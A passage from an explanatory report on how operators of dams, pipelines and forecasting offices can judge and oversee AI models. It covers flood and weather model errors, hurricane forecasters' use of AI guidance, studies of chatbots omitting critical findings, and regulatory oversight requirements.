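Requiring the same day is strict, because a forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm if the flood arrives at one in the morning instead of eleven the night before. The physics-based global system also scored much worse under these rules, and Google has since built a second version of its model.

The choice of threshold matters more to an operator. If a model always underestimates flow by 30 percent, its own 100-year threshold is also 30 percent too low, so it can still show that a flood will be exceptional. That is useful to someone deciding whether to call in extra staff. Google's scoring is less suited to a dam engineer comparing the forecast flow with the spillway's capacity, who would be using a number 30 percent too small.

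ECMWF's new river model, AIFL, has the opposite trade-off. In tests on 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024, it gave no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year level but missed some floods, particularly the rarest (Taccari, Tazi et al., 2026, *AIFL*). If that holds up in daily use, operators should act quickly on its alerts but not treat the absence of an alert as strong evidence of safety. AIFL matched or beat Google's model at 43 percent of the stations they shared, so neither is clearly better everywhere.

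### Why the errors are hard to foresee

An experienced engineer can often guess how an ordinary instrument will fail. After a flood, for example, the engineer knows that the riverbed may have moved, which would make the calculated flow wrong. A machine learning model, however, can fail for reasons that nobody working with it would suspect.

Earlier versions of AIFS had run in trials four times a day since October 2023. In slides, ECMWF (2026) describes very good results after the 2025 launch, followed by a fault in the rain forecasts that staff nicknamed "Rain Pox". A corrected version replaced the first after six months.

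In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics model, including how it represents snow on sea ice. AIFS takes its starting conditions from that model, and *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the existing versions of AIFS did worse with the new starting conditions. ECMWF retrained AIFS on five months of trial data. The retrained version handled the changed inputs better than the old one did, but its errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30 percent larger than before the upgrade.

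The same thing could happen to a learned leak detector when a company replaces its flow meters or when the pipeline runs differently. The laboratory detector that Suleiman and colleagues re-examined lost much of its accuracy on flow conditions missing from its training data.

AIFS depends on the physics model's starting conditions, so agreement between the two is also weaker confirmation than it looks. If those conditions are wrong, both forecasts can be wrong, just as the seismic stations that shared a faulty data link failed together.

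### Models that change before people know them

People learn how far to trust a system by seeing when it is right. They have had little time to do this with AI weather models.

| Date | Change | What a user had to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AIFS 1.0 starts | Everything |
| August 2025 | AIFS 1.1 | Rain forecasts |
| December 2025 | AIGFS 1.0 starts | Hurricane tracks better than before, intensity worse |
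| May 2026 | AIFS 2 | Surface temperatures, especially in the Arctic |
| July 2026 | AIGFS 1.1 | Hurricane intensity, rain and long-range detail |

WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* notes that AIGFS is weak at forecasting hurricane intensity. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) announced an improvement the same day the new version started running. A forecaster who had learned to discount AIGFS's intensity forecasts had to decide during hurricane season whether to keep doing so.

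Agencies upgrade physics models too, so this is a difference of degree. But an engineer whose dam faces a serious flood every five years may never use the same version of an AI model in two of them. Personal experience with the model is then almost useless, and the engineer has to rely on published test results instead. The National Weather Service opened public pages of such results in June 2026 (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026). These pages are helpful, but a new version starts with almost no record.

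### How hurricane forecasters judge AI guidance

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in live forecasting in 2025, which gives some evidence of how experts combine them with their own judgement. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's official forecasts with the available models. The average of Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly beat the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the Google model's track forecasts again beat the others, including the official ones, through 6 September.

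In hindsight, the forecasters could have reduced their average track error by copying the Google model more often. But they had reason not to, since the model had no long record and was not available for the season's first storms. They also try to keep a forecast steady, because people can't plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours.

The forecasters were better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025 and included Google's model only in 2025. It is good evidence that experts add something to the older models, but weak evidence that they add as much to the newest.

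In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett argues that AI and physics models are useful together because they make different kinds of errors. He also says that forecasters need to understand why a model gave its result, and that research on this will take a few more years.

Hurricane forecasters are unusually well placed to learn from experience. In 2025 they issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic alone and found out within five days how accurate each one was. Pipeline controllers have far fewer chances to learn, because a controller may see only one real leak in a whole career.

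### A chatbot or a dashboard?

A language model lets an operator ask a question instead of searching through screens. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. They gave 134 industrial managers three tasks about a simulated factory. About half used an ordinary dashboard, and the rest used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that drew on the same data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the others required combining more information.

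| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task. Its lead in accuracy shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest, where any difference was too small to be sure of.

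Chatbot users rated all three tasks as less demanding, including the hardest, on which they were no faster or more accurate. A controller may therefore not notice when an assistant has stopped helping. The managers showed some caution. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answer alone than on the dashboard's, but were more willing to rely on the chatbot once they had checked it with another tool.

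The managers in this study worked with a static set of data and faced no hazard, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer model would probably get more of the hard questions right. But it would still present its answers one after another, while a dashboard shows several readings at once, so a person can notice when two of them disagree.

The closest evidence from process control suggests the same. Amazu and colleagues found that adding AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant did not significantly reduce failures.

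### What a narrow question leaves out

An assistant can also answer a question correctly but leave out something more important. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this by giving four language models 64 written descriptions of chest scans, with different instructions. Each description mentioned a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung.

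The models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when instructed to report everything significant. They mentioned it in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when instructed to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and never when instructed to report only the nodule.

The last result is unsurprising because the models followed their instructions. The middle result is more worrying because a busy doctor could easily phrase a request that way without wanting the other finding left out. Shin found the same effect in driving scenarios, though it was weaker, apparently because the hazards were more obvious.

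Three more powerful models gave very different results on a subset of the scans. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding every time it gave a valid answer to a narrow request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases. Developers have released newer models since these tests in June 2026, so the rates may have changed. A company can't assume that a more capable model will report a finding it wasn't asked for, so it should test the model it plans to use.

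Shin did not test infrastructure, but a similar case could arise there. On the morning of the Refugio spill, the controller was busy with a pump that had stopped. If he had asked an assistant about the pump, it might have explained the problem accurately without mentioning that pressure had collapsed elsewhere on the line.

Shin had a second model reread each case with an open instruction to flag anything critical that the first had omitted. It recovered every omission in 24 scenarios, but it also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases that contained no such danger. At that rate, if 1 summary in 1,000 hid a real hazard, the control room would get about 125 false alerts for each true one.

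### Which problems stay the same?

The base rate still affects how many alarms are true, even with a better model. Suppose a learned detector on the imaginary pipeline cut false alarms a hundredfold and still caught 95 percent of leaks. About 1 alarm in 3 would be true, instead of 1 in 185, and shutting down for every alarm would clearly be worthwhile. But because the alarm would sound only about once in seven years, many controllers would face their first one with no practice.

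A better model also can't give people the authority to act on its warnings. The operators at Marshall who suspected a leak could read the instruments, and a more accurate alarm would still have gone to the analyst who explained away the first ones. In Kerr County, the officials were asleep. In both places, a better model would have helped only if someone had also changed who had to respond and what they had to do.

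Language models may make automated warnings easier to misapply, because they will usually try to answer any question. An ordinary river gauge gives only the water's height, but an assistant with access to that gauge could also tell an engineer how much water will reach the reservoir, without mentioning that a tributary joins the river below the gauge.

### Do the proposed safeguards work?

One proposal is for operators to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper about nuclear safety reviews, cites several medical studies in which clinicians answered a question, saw a computer's advice and answered again. Committing to an answer first did not stop them from changing correct answers to incorrect ones, at rates of 6 to 11 percent.

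It did leave a record of the change, which a control room could use. If an operator suspects a leak and then drops the idea after reading the AI's explanation, a second person could check the original readings before anyone restarts the pumps. The check takes a few minutes, so it suits pipelines and dams better than systems where operators must act within seconds.

Adding explanations to the system's advice is a weaker safeguard. In a US trial that Stein describes, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, biased advice still lowered it by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. Assuming the smaller gain from accurate advice, such a system would lower accuracy overall if its advice were biased in more than about one in five cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)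 = 0.20).

Displays of uncertainty have better support. People in the road-salting experiments made better decisions when they saw probabilities, provided the probabilities were reliable. The AI ensembles meet that condition for record heat three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues found that records happened 48 percent more often than the physics ensemble predicted, while the AI ensembles were within about 6 percent. This evidence doesn't extend to a language model's confident wording, which isn't a tested probability.

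Companies can also monitor a model's inputs and warn the operator when they look unlike its training data. This should catch a pipeline running at a speed the detector wasn't trained on. It might not have caught the change that disrupted AIFS, because each new temperature could have looked ordinary on its own. A more basic problem is that rare disasters also produce unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor will often go off at the same time as a true warning. An operator should respond by checking another instrument, never by ignoring the model.

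Running the old and new versions side by side would let operators see what has changed before they depend on the new one. ECMWF (2026) plans a six-month trial of its next physics upgrade. That is long enough to compare everyday forecasts but usually too short to compare flood forecasts. A river that floods seriously once in five years has only about a 10 percent chance of doing so during the trial. Agencies can include more floods in the comparison by pooling many rivers or replaying past storms, as long as the new model was not trained on those storms. They also can't keep the old version indefinitely as a fallback, because its inputs may change, as they did for AIFS.

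None of these safeguards has had a good trial in a working control room. Displays of uncertainty have the strongest experimental support of the five, and parallel running is the easiest to justify without more research because it mainly requires computing time.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Under the article, developers should also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

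In infrastructure, this applies to AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It probably doesn't cover a weather forecast that a dam engineer only consults. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

Operators benefit from the power to override a system only if they have a reason to use it and other evidence to check. Making them aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because in experiments warnings and instructions have done little to prevent the bias, while practice with a system that sometimes fails has done more. A stop button is only a partial solution, because stopping the AI may leave operators to run by hand a process they have rarely controlled.

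In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and other allied countries on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is not legally binding. It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before connecting it to live equipment, and have a safe way to keep operating if the AI fails. It also says language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems.

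That still lets a controller ask a language model what an alarm means and then make the decision personally. Formally, a human has decided, but if the model's answer left out a drop in pressure, the controller may not have known there was a decision to make.
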